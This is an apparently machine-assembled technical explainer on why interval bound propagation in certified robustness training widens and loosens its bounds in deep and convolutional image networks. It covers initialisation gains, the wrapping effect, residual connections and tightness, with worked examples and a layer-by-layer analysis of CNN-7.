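# Why interval bound propagation becomes unstable in deep and convolutional networks, and how this limits the learning rate

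## Interval bounds and certified training

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a way to prove that small changes to a neural network's input cannot change its answer. It starts from a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for every input value, and computes such limits for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the outputs. If the correct class still scores highest at the worst outputs these limits allow, the proof is complete. Training on those worst outputs produces networks for which such proofs succeed more often. However, the intervals tend to widen at each layer, and in a deep or convolutional network they can be huge before training starts. Training sometimes diverges or collapses, but published recipes work with ordinary learning rates (the size of each training step), so preventing these failures does not require a tiny one.

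### Lower and upper bounds on the worst case

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a network give a wrong answer. In image classification the usual rule lets an attacker change every pixel value at once, each by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The permitted images form a box around the original, which papers write as an ℓ∞ ball. Training against such an attacker is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

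$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here θ is the weights of the network f, δ is the perturbation, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner maximum finds the image in the box with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to make that loss low. Computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*), so it can't be done at every training step for a network of useful size.

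Adversarial training uses a lower bound on the maximum loss in the box. Its standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), increases the loss in small steps and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it. The final image is in the box, so its loss cannot exceed the true maximum, but it can be well below it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. PGD was run on a handwritten eight from the MNIST test set with ε = 0.1, using 200 steps and ten random restarts. The network classified every image that PGD produced as an eight, but an exhaustive solver then found an image in the same box that the network classified as a two.

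Certified training works from the other side and minimises a number that the true maximum cannot exceed:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \;\le\; L_{\text{cert}}$$

If the upper bound is low enough, no attack within the radius succeeds, including attacks not yet invented. The drawback is that the bound is loose. When it is far above the true value, much of training goes into tightening the bound, and ordinary accuracy suffers. Kaulen and colleagues note that certified networks generally do far worse on clean images than conventionally trained ones.

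### The interval rule

An affine layer, whether fully connected or convolutional, computes Wz + b from its input z. IBP describes each incoming interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half the interval's width. The outgoing centre and radius are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. The absolute value is there because an input with weight −3 can push the output up just as far as an input with weight +3; it only has to move the other way. IBP assumes that all inputs push in the same direction at once. Positive and negative weights partly cancel when an ordinary image passes through the layer, but they never cancel in the radius, and this is where the widening starts.

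The ReLU activation, which outputs max(0, z), is easier because it never decreases, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. An interval wholly above zero passes through unchanged, one wholly below zero shrinks to the single point 0, and one that contains zero loses its negative part. In the last case, the neuron may be on or off depending on the input, and the literature calls it unstable, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. Unstable neurons are normal and do not imply unstable training.

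Propagating the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass over the training data) for standard training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training, and two minutes for an earlier certified method by Eric Wong and others.

At the output layer each class has a raw score, its logit. IBP combines the lower limit $l_y$ for the correct class with the upper limit $u_j$ for every other class, and puts these worst-case logits into the usual cross-entropy loss:

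$$L_{\text{cert}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{\,u_j - l_y}\Big)$$

Gowal and colleagues train on κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the certified loss. They start with κ = 1 and lower it to 0.5 or 0 during training.

### A worked example with two hidden neurons

For the input (0.5, 0.4) and ε = 0.1, x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5]. If the hidden neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, their centres are 0.1 and 0.4. Every weight is 1 or −1, so both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the intervals are [−0.1, 0.3] and [0.2, 0.6]. The first interval contains zero, so its neuron is unstable and the ReLU clips the interval to [0, 0.3]. The ReLU leaves the second interval unchanged.

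The hidden outputs are z₁ and z₂. The correct class A has the logit 2z₂, and the wrong class B has the logit z₁ + z₂. IBP bounds A's logit within [0.4, 1.2] and B's within [0.2, 0.9]. The worst-case logit difference, B at its highest minus A at its lowest, is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This is positive, so the proof fails. The certified loss is ln(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.974.

Part of that failure is avoidable, because the bounds on A and B assume different values of z₂. A is lowest when z₂ is 0.2, and B is highest when z₂ is 0.6. Gowal and colleagues remove this contradiction by merging the last layer with the subtraction. B − A then simplifies to z₁ − z₂, which has an upper bound of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The proof still fails because this bound is positive, even though no input in the box fools the network. z₁ = 0.3 requires x₁ = 0.6, while z₂ = 0.2 requires x₁ = 0.4, so the two can't occur together, and the largest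 possible value of B − A is −0.1.

| Quantity | B − A | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | −0.3 | 0.554 |
| True worst case in the box | −0.1 | 0.644 |
| IBP with the last layer merged | 0.1 | 0.744 |
| IBP through every layer | 0.5 | 0.974 |

These gaps are mild, but they become large when the intervals are wide, because the loss is roughly equal to the difference when the difference is large. A worst-case difference of 1,000 gives a loss of about 1,000, while a ten-class network that scores all classes equally has an ordinary loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

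The usual measure of success is verified error, the share of test examples for which the verifier fails to prove that the prediction is correct over the whole input box. It includes misclassified examples and real vulnerabilities, but also cases like the example above, where the network is robust but the verifier can't prove it. Verified error therefore depends on the verifier. For networks trained with IBP on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Gowal and colleagues report a verified error of 55.88% at ε = 2/255 when IBP does the checking and 49.98% when a much slower solver does. At ε = 8/255, the figures are 68.44% and 67.96%. PGD attacks at this larger radius already produce an error of 65.23%, so at most 3.21 percentage points of the IBP figure can come from robust examples that IBP failed to verify.

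### CNN-7 and the usual benchmarks

Most of the experiments in this literature use one convolutional network, CNN-7. It has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, then a hidden layer of 512 neurons, then a classifier. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) gives the remaining details: 3×3 kernels, padding of 1, and a stride of 2 in the third convolution only. The fan-in of a layer, the number of inputs that feed one of its neurons, follows from these choices. For a convolution it is the kernel area times the number of input channels. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 32×32 pixels and three colour channels, the layers look like this:

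| Layer | Filters or neurons | Fan-in |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 64 | 27 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 | 576 |
| Convolution 3 | 128 | 576 |
| Convolution 4 | 128 | 1,152 |
| Convolution 5 | 128 | 1,152 |
| Hidden layer | 512 | 32,768 |
| Classifier | 10 | 512 |

The "large" model of Gowal and colleagues has the same layers, with about 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters. Later versions differ mainly in batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a stable mean and variance. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds it after every convolutional and fully connected layer, whereas earlier work had left it out of some or all layers.

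On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the common radii are 0.1 to 0.4 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs. The MNIST radii can be much larger because the digits are nearly black and white and stay legible when their pixels shift well towards grey. Radii are hard to compare across papers for two reasons. Some groups train at a larger radius than they test; Gowal and colleagues report MNIST results at 0.3 for networks they trained at 0.4. Others measure the radius after rescaling the pixels, so an early CIFAR-10 result reported at "0.03" corresponds to about 2/255, or 0.008, on the 0-to-1 scale.

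### Who introduced IBP training

Interval arithmetic is decades older than deep learning. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) brought it into training in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, as part of a broader framework from program analysis that calls the plain interval version the Box domain. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) confirms that Box and IBP are the same. Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues made the method competitive. Shi and colleagues say that Mirman's group first trained a network with interval bounds and that Gowal's group made the method more effective, while Kaulen and colleagues credit only Gowal's group. Shi's account fits the record better, since Gowal and colleagues describe their work as improving a known approach through a cross-entropy loss, the merged last layer and a training schedule. On MNIST at ε = 0.3,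 they list a verified error of 18.0% for Mirman's medium-sized network and 9.74% for their own, although Mirman's figure comes from only 500 test images.

### Three meanings of instability

"Unstable" can refer to the arithmetic, to the intervals or to the training run, and the remedies are different in each case.

Floating-point arithmetic can fail through rounding or overflow. Rounding can invalidate a proof, because a bound that is off in its last digit is no longer guaranteed to hold. Verification researchers study this problem in its own right. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents a verifier whose guarantees hold under floating-point arithmetic, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines interval analysis directly on floating-point numbers.

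Very wide intervals can cause overflow, which occurs when a value is too large for its number format. The largest finite value is 65,504 in the standard 16-bit format and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in the 32-bit one. For CNN-7 in its first epoch on CIFAR-10, with a conventional initialisation, Shi and colleagues report that the logarithm of the ratio between the interval widths at the last layer and the input is 16.29. If that is a natural logarithm, the ratio is about 12 million. An input box with ε = 8/255 is about 0.06 wide, so at the same ratio the final intervals would be about 750,000 wide, which is too large for the 16-bit format but far below the 32-bit limit. If the logarithm is to base 10, the width is around 10¹⁵, still more than twenty orders of magnitude below the 32-bit limit. Reaching that limit would take a far deeper network. In the same paper's measurements, a convolution with a fan-in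 of 1,152 widens the intervals about 8.5 times, and at that rate it would take more than forty such layers in a row, without normalisation, to overflow. The exponential in the loss overflows more easily, since e⁸⁹ already exceeds the 32-bit maximum, but standard implementations avoid this by subtracting the largest logit first.

So overflow is a concern for 16-bit training at full radius, but it is a poor explanation for failures in 32-bit training. In the certified-training literature, "instability" mostly refers to other problems. Shi and colleagues describe "exploded bounds", intervals that grow through the layers of a newly initialised network, and separately describe training runs that diverge or get stuck at a useless solution. They link exploded bounds to these failed runs, but they also blame IBP training's tendency to switch too many neurons off permanently.

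When Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4 without raising the radius gradually from zero, no model exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A network that labels every image "one" gets exactly this accuracy, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits are ones. Such a network is useless as a classifier, even though it is perfectly robust and its intervals may be very narrow.

The same paper's abstract nevertheless calls IBP "fast and stable", and the phrase remains in the peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. The claim applies only to IBP with a suitable loss and a carefully tuned schedule, and ten independent MNIST runs with that recipe gave consistent results. The introduction reports "unstable performance" when IBP is applied "blindly". According to the appendix, the radius needs such careful scheduling mainly because larger models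 can make the intermediate intervals explode.

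## How intervals widen from layer to layer

Intervals widen rapidly in larger models because IBP computes a new box at every layer. A layer rotates, stretches and shears the set of possible values, so the edges of that set rarely stay parallel to the axes. Lower and upper limits can only describe a box whose edges are parallel to the axes, so each new box also contains points that no input can produce. The next layer's box has to cover the outputs from these points too, which makes the intervals wider still. Interval mathematicians call this the wrapping effect.

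### The wrapping effect

*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this widening with a square that each step rotates by 45 degrees. After the first rotation the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The next step rotates that box instead of the original square, so the sides grow by a factor of √2 again. After 20 rotations the box's sides are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as long as at the start, although the original square, having made two and a half full turns, would still fit exactly into a box of its original size.

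As a network layer, this rotation has two neurons with two weights each, and every weight is 0.707 or −0.707. The absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 1.414, so the interval rule multiplies every radius by 1.414.

The rule makes no error within a single layer. If the inputs can take every combination of values in their box, each neuron reaches its upper limit for some input, so no smaller radius would be correct. The error enters at the next layer, when IBP assumes that the outputs can also take every combination of values in their box. In the earlier example with two hidden neurons, IBP combined z₁ = 0.3 with z₂ = 0.2, although no input in the box produces both.

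Intervals can widen extremely fast even in a tiny system. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) describes a digital filter whose next value is 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a nearly constant input. In ordinary arithmetic, the output rises to about 22 and then settles near 14. In interval arithmetic, an initial width of 0.1 passes 100 after ten steps and 10³³ after a hundred. Widths add even when the values are subtracted, so they follow the same recurrence with +0.9 in place of −0.9. In the long run, each step multiplies a disturbance by 0.95 in the original recurrence, but multiplies the interval widths by 2.2.

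Interval specialists have long had methods that reduce the problem by rotating the box along with the set. The best known, Lohner's method, factorises a matrix at every step. According to Revol, it takes about d³ operations per step for d variables, whereas the plain rule takes about d². In a layer with thousands of neurons, the bounds would therefore take thousands of times longer to compute.

The wrapping effect also gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) calculate how much a box widens under random orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths and generalise rotations to n dimensions. One such matrix widens a box by a factor of about √(2n/π). The maximum is √n, which the 45-degree rotation reaches for n = 2. IBP multiplies the width by this factor of about √(2n/π) at every layer, so after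 k layers the
 factor is raised to the power k. The smallest box around the true set widens by the factor only once, however many layers there are, because the product of k orthogonal matrices is itself an orthogonal matrix. With five layers of 576 inputs each, the IBP box is about 2.6 million times as wide as the original, while the smallest box is about 19 times as wide.

### The width gain of one layer

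The calculation for orthogonal matrices leaves out the ReLU. Shi and colleagues include it, and derive how fast the intervals of a newly initialised network widen on average. Let Δᵢ be the width of a neuron's interval in layer i before the ReLU, and Δᵢ⁺ the width after it. Width is twice the radius, so it obeys the same interval rule:

$$\Delta_i = |W_i|\,\Delta_{i-1}^{+}$$

For one neuron, this is a sum of nᵢ terms, where nᵢ is the layer's fan-in. Each term is an absolute weight times an incoming width. At initialisation the weights of layer i are fresh random numbers, unrelated to the widths that reach them, so the average of each product is the product of the averages:

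$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta_i) = n_i \; \mathbb{E}|W_i| \; \mathbb{E}(\Delta_{i-1}^{+})$$

The ReLU then halves the average width. Suppose a neuron has the interval [1, 5]. Reversing the signs of all its weights turns this into [−5, −1], and if the weights are symmetric about zero, the two cases are equally likely. The ReLU keeps the whole width of 4 in one case and none of it in the other, so the average is 2. An interval that contains zero gives the same result. The ReLU cuts [−1, 3] to a width of 3 and its mirror image [−3, 1] to a width of 1, and the average is again half of 4. Every interval has a mirror image of equal width, so

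$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{i-1}^{+}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{i-1})$$

Substituting this into the previous equation gives the width gain, which Shi and colleagues call the difference gain:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_i)}{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{i-1})} = \frac{n_i}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W_i|$$

The formula holds for a plain feedforward network without batch normalisation. The weights must be distributed symmetrically about zero and be independent of the incoming widths, and the biases must be zero or also distributed symmetrically about zero. Shi and colleagues also assume that the weights are independent of one another, but the averages don't depend on this, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent.

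A gain of 1 keeps the interval widths steady from layer to layer. A much larger gain makes them explode, and Shi and colleagues warn that a much smaller one is also harmful because the ordinary signal would fade along with the widths.

The perturbation radius ε does not appear in the formula. Doubling ε doubles the expected width in every layer, so even a network with large gains has narrow intervals when ε is close to zero. The share of unstable neurons does not appear either, because the ReLU halves the average width whether few or nearly all of the intervals contain zero.

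### Gains of the usual initialisations

Conventional initialisations are designed to keep the ordinary signal about the same size from layer to layer. A neuron adds up n terms with random signs, which partly cancel, so the sum is typically about √n times as large as one term. These schemes compensate by giving the weights a typical size proportional to 1/√n. But the terms in an interval's width are all positive and add up to about n times one term, so with weights of that size, each layer multiplies the width by a factor proportional to √n.

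In the scheme that Shi and colleagues list as Xavier uniform, for example, weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/√n and 1/√n. The mean absolute weight is half of 1/√n, and the gain is

$$\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{4}$$

They also measured the gain of each scheme over 100 random trials, using the fan-ins that occur in CNN-7:

| Initialisation | Gain | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
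|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier uniform | 0.25√n | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier Gaussian | 0.40√n | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Orthogonal | no formula given | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming Gaussian | 0.56√n | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Kaiming uniform | 0.61√n | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |

The formula for Kaiming uniform, (√6/4)√n, corrects the paper's (√3/4)√n. The corrected formula fits the measured values at all four sizes. The paper's version would give 10.4 at n = 576, where the measured value is 14.70.

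Shi and colleagues give no formula for the orthogonal weights that Gowal's group used, but the result of Krukowski and colleagues implies one, half of √(2n/π). It gives 9.57 at n = 576, 13.54 at 1,152 and 72.2 at 32,768, almost exactly the measured values. Krukowski and colleagues derived this growth rate from the geometry of boxes, and Shi and colleagues found it independently through random trials.

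The name "Xavier uniform" is slightly misleading. The range from −1/√n to 1/√n is the default in the software library PyTorch, whereas the original formula of Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio also depends on the number of outputs. For a layer with as many outputs as inputs, the original formula gives a range √3 times as wide, which would raise the gain to 0.43√n, slightly above that of Xavier Gaussian. The low values in the top row therefore come from smaller weights, not from the uniform shape of the distribution.

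Smaller weights also shrink the ordinary signal. Without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant scales its outputs and its interval widths by the same factor. Under the PyTorch default, the typical size of the signal falls to about 0.41 times its previous value at each ReLU layer, whereas Kaiming initialisation keeps it constant. Relative to the signal, the intervals therefore widen by a factor of 0.61√n per layer under both uniform schemes. The raw gain still determines the initial certified loss, but rescaling the weights alone does not make the network easier to verify.

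Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary IBP for 160 epochs and got a verified error of 67.01% with the default initialisation and 68.07% with Kaiming initialisation. They attribute the difference to Kaiming's larger gain. However, this version of CNN-7 had batch normalisation after every hidden layer, which cancels most of the effect of a layer's weight scale on the intervals, so the result agrees with their theory but is weak evidence for it. Their own initialisation, which makes the weights proportional to 1/n and so brings the gain down to 1, is a more direct test.

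### CNN-7 layer by layer

Multiplying the layers' gains gives the widening across a whole network. The table below shows this for CNN-7 without batch normalisation, using the PyTorch default weights. The values are calculated from the formula √n/4, with the average width after the first convolution set to 1.

| Layer | Fan-in | Gain | Average width before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | – | 1 |
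| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.00 | 6 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.00 | 36 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.48 | 305 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.48 | 2,590 |
| Hidden layer | 32,768 | 45.25 | 117,000 |

The inputs to the first convolution are pixels, which have not passed through a ReLU, so their interval widths are not halved. The gain of this layer is n times the mean absolute weight, or √27/2 ≈ 2.6, twice the 1.30 in the table of initialisations. The intervals widen by a factor of about 305,000 from the input box to the hidden layer. The classifier has a fan-in of 512 and widens them by a further factor of 5.7, for a total of about 1.7 million. At ε = 8/255, the intervals of the logits would be about 108,000 wide.

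Zero padding makes these figures slightly too high. At the edge of the image, a convolution takes some of its inputs from the padding, which is always zero and so has no width. Accounting for this lowers the average width at the hidden layer, relative to the first convolution, from 117,000 to roughly 100,000.

The choice of initialisation matters much more, because its constant applies at every layer. Over the same five layers, Xavier Gaussian or orthogonal weights give about 1.2 million, Kaiming Gaussian 6.9 million and Kaiming uniform 10.3 million.

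Judging by that last number, the 16.29 from CNN-7's first epoch is almost certainly a natural logarithm, which means a width ratio of about 12 million. In base 10 it would mean about 10¹⁶. The network had batch normalisation, which scales the shrinking signal back up, and the intervals with it. With default weights, this raises the gains to the Kaiming uniform values and the estimate to 10.3 million. It is partly luck that the estimate comes so close to 12 million, because it leaves out the first convolution and training had already begun to change the weights. But a base-10 logarithm would mean the estimate was wrong by nine orders of magnitude, which is very unlikely.

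The calculation applies only to the starting weights, because after one training step the weights are no longer independent random numbers. The certified loss also pushes them towards values that give narrower intervals. In the same run, Shi and colleagues saw the logarithm fall from 16.29 to 11.90 within the first few epochs. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio fell by a factor of about 80, to a still very large value of nearly 150,000.

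### Why convolutional networks are prone to this

With the default weights, a convolution with k×k kernels and c input channels has a gain of k√c/4. Doubling the input channels multiplies the gain by 1.4, and replacing 3×3 kernels with 5×5 ones multiplies it by 1.7. A 3×3 convolution with 512 input channels, a common size in large image networks, has a gain of 17. Only layers with fewer than 16 inputs per neuron have a gain below 1, and image networks rarely have such layers, apart from an occasional first layer.

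Image size does not affect the gain of a convolution, since each neuron takes input from only a small patch. Convolutions therefore widen the intervals less than the fully connected layers they replace. If CNN-7's second convolution were fully connected, each neuron would have 65,536 inputs and the layer's gain would be 64 instead of 6. However, convolutional networks usually have many layers, and the gains multiply.

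CNN-7 loses this advantage after its fifth and last convolution. That convolution produces 128 channels of 16×16 values, which the network flattens into a list of 32,768 numbers. Every neuron in the hidden layer takes the whole list as input, so the gain is 45.25, larger than those of the second and third convolutions combined. This gain depends on the image size. With the same layers, a 64×64 image would give a fan-in of 131,072 and a gain of 90.5.

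Averaging each channel over all its positions before the hidden layer would reduce the fan-in to 128 and the gain to 2.8. The averaging itself would not widen the intervals, because its weights are positive and add up to 1. But narrow intervals at the start of training do not guarantee a good trained network. Shi and colleagues removed the average pooling layer from another of their networks, a Wide-ResNet, because the layer harmed every training method they considered.

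Overlapping patches also widen the intervals. When a 3×3 kernel moves one pixel sideways, six of the nine pixels under it stay the same, so neighbouring neurons depend largely on the same inputs. Each neuron in the next layer combines a 3×3 patch of these neurons, and the input pixel at the centre affects all nine. IBP allows that pixel to take a different value for each of the nine neurons.

A one-dimensional example shows how IBP's intervals become too wide. Suppose one layer computes the differences between neighbouring pixels, x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₄, and the next layer adds them up. Each difference has a radius of 2ε, so IBP gives the sum a radius of 6ε. But x₂ and x₃ cancel, so the sum is x₁ − x₄ and its true radius is 2ε. With nine differences, IBP would give a radius of 18ε, although the true radius would still be 2ε. *Spelunking the Deep* (2022), a computer-graphics paper that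 bounds the values of neural networks over regions of space, also reports that linear layers involve a great deal of cancellation, which basic interval arithmetic misses.

The gain in IBP interval width depends only on the fan-in and the weights, so overlap between neurons' inputs does not increase it. Overlap does affect tightness, the true width divided by the IBP width, which Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measure separately in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. Fully connected layers have the same problem as convolutions, since all neurons in a fully connected layer share the same inputs.

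### Residual connections

Many deep image networks use residual connections, which add a layer's input h to its output f(h) and pass the sum h + f(h) to the next layer. IBP adds the widths of the two terms, so a residual connection raises a layer's gain from g to 1 + g.

Shi and colleagues calculate this for layers whose own gain is 1. The connection then doubles the interval width regardless of fan-in, so ten such layers in a row widen the intervals 1,024 times, as much as the 20 rotations do. Halving the weights that follow each connection would cancel the doubling.

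The factor of 2 applies only when g is close to 1. With the default weights and a fan-in of 576, a residual connection raises the gain from 6 to 7, or 17%. A connection that skips two such layers raises it from 36 to 37. In a conventionally initialised network, most of the widening therefore comes from the layers themselves, and residual connections become important only after a better initialisation lowers the layers' gains.

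The two terms of the sum also depend on the same input, which IBP ignores. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simple example of this dependency problem. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x − x within [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0. The problem is milder in a residual layer with f(h) = −h/2. The layer's output h + f(h) equals h/2, so the true output interval is half as wide as the input interval, but IBP computes one that is one and a half times as wide as the input interval.

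## Why depth makes the bounds loose as well as wide

Scaling down the weights of a network without biases narrows its IBP intervals, but it also shrinks the logits by the same factor, so IBP verifies exactly as many predictions as before. Whether a proof succeeds depends on how many times wider the IBP intervals are than the true range of the outputs, and rescaling the weights does not change that ratio.

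Mao and colleagues measure the overshoot with the tightness τ, which is the true width divided by the IBP width. A tightness of 1 means that the bounds are exact, and a tightness of 0.01 means that they are 100 times as wide as the true bounds.

The certified loss of an untrained network depends on both the width and the looseness of its bounds. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) compares this loss across architectures on CIFAR-10. The initial loss of CNN-7 is almost two orders of magnitude higher than that of a five-layer network, and the initial loss of an 18-layer residual network is several orders of magnitude higher than both. A better scale for the weights could remove much of that difference without making the bounds any less loose.

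### Cancellation in a linear network

The true range of a ReLU network's outputs is hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues begin with deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights and no activation functions. Such a network computes nothing that a single layer could not, but IBP still goes through it layer by layer. For weight matrices W₁ to W_L and an input radius ε, the two radii are

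$$r_{\text{true}} = \big|W_L \cdots W_2 W_1\big|\,\epsilon, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon$$

The true radius and the IBP radius differ only in when the absolute value is taken. IBP takes the absolute value of each matrix before multiplying them, which prevents the cancellation between positive and negative terms that can occur when the matrices are multiplied first, as they are for the true radius.

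Suppose both layers of a two-layer network use the same matrix:

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W_2 W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1| = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The first output adds these two numbers, so x₂ cancels and leaves 2x₁. With an input radius of 0.1, each output has a true radius of 0.2, but IBP gives 0.4 because it still counts the input that canceled. The tightness is therefore 0.5. Dividing all the weights by 10 shrinks the radii to 0.002 and 0.004 but leaves the tightness at 0.5.

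For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure tightness locally. Within a very small box around an image, no neuron switches on or off, so the network is linear there and the two formulas apply to the neurons that are on. They compared this local tightness with results from an exact solver on a small convolutional network. On MNIST, the average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at a radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the local measure overstated the tightness of an IBP-trained network by about 1.2%.

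### Tightness at initialisation

In a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons, n paths connect each input to each output, one through each hidden neuron. Each path contributes the product of its two weights. With random weights, the sum of these products grows only like √n, while the IBP total grows like n, just as in a single layer. For Gaussian weights, the ratio of the average true width to the average IBP width is

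$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}{n\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. With one hidden neuron the tightness is 1, since a single path has nothing to cancel against. It is 0.79 with two neurons and about 0.056 with 500, where the IBP intervals are 18 times too wide. The approximation on the right is the reciprocal of √(2n/π), the factor by which Krukowski and colleagues found that a random orthogonal matrix widens a box.

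A ReLU layer loosens the bounds slightly less. For a given input, about half of the hidden neurons are off, which leaves half as many paths and raises the tightness by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.414 in wide layers. In simulations on MNIST, Mao and colleagues measured 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, although the convolutional network does not fully meet the proof's assumptions.

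Every further layer multiplies the looseness. For a linear network with L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has d_min neurons, Mao and colleagues prove that

$$\tau \le \tau(d_{\min})^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With seven layers and a width of 500, the exponent is 3 and the bound is 0.056³ ≈ 0.00018. The IBP intervals are therefore at least about 5,700 times too wide.

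The real tightness is probably much lower, because the proof takes the layers in pairs and counts only the cancellation inside each pair. The result for orthogonal matrices suggests that each of the six hidden layers contributes a full factor of 0.056, which would put the tightness near 3 × 10⁻⁸. With ReLUs, the same estimate gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

None of these formulas depends on the size of the weights, so an initialisation that keeps the interval widths constant cannot stop tightness from falling. Mao and colleagues tested this with the initialisation of Shi and colleagues. As they made the untrained network deeper, its certified loss improved slightly while its tightness fell exponentially.

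### When the bounds are exact

IBP is exact when nothing cancels. In a two-layer linear network, this happens if and only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them have the same sign, ignoring any that are zero. Networks without negative weights satisfy this condition, but so do some networks with them:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 \\ -5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

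Removing all the minus signs before multiplying gives 3, 2, 5 and 3, the same absolute values as on the right, so the tightness is 1.

The condition is still very restrictive. In a network with no zero weights, four paths through any one hidden neuron connect two inputs to two outputs. Each path contributes the product of its two weights. The four paths share four weights, each of which appears in two paths, so the product of the four contributions is a square and therefore positive. If the bounds are exact, each contribution has the same sign as the total effect of that path's input on its output, so the product of the four total effects is also positive. The signs of any three total effects therefore determine the sign of the fourth.

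This means that all the outputs must respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or its exact reverse. If the score for "cat" rises with each of two pixels, the score for "dog" must either rise with both or fall with both. In a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely. Extra layers make the condition stricter because more paths have to agree in sign.

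Bounds can still be exact when the signs break the pattern if some weights are zero. For example, they are exact if the first layer copies its input and the second computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The same applies to some extent in ReLU networks, because a neuron that is off removes the paths through it, and different images switch off different neurons.

### Why IBP training raises tightness

The certified loss depends on the IBP radii, so training encourages smaller radii. Training can reduce them by making the network less sensitive to its input, but this also shrinks the true radii and makes the classes harder to tell apart. It can also arrange the weights so that their contributions cancel less, which brings the IBP radii closer to the true ones.

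Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training favours the tighter bounds. Let R(ε) be the average certified loss and R(0) the ordinary loss. The theorem gives

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta \big(R(\epsilon) - R(0)\big),\; \nabla_\theta\, \tau \big\rangle \le 0$$

so a very small gradient step against the extra loss that the box causes never lowers the tightness, to first order.

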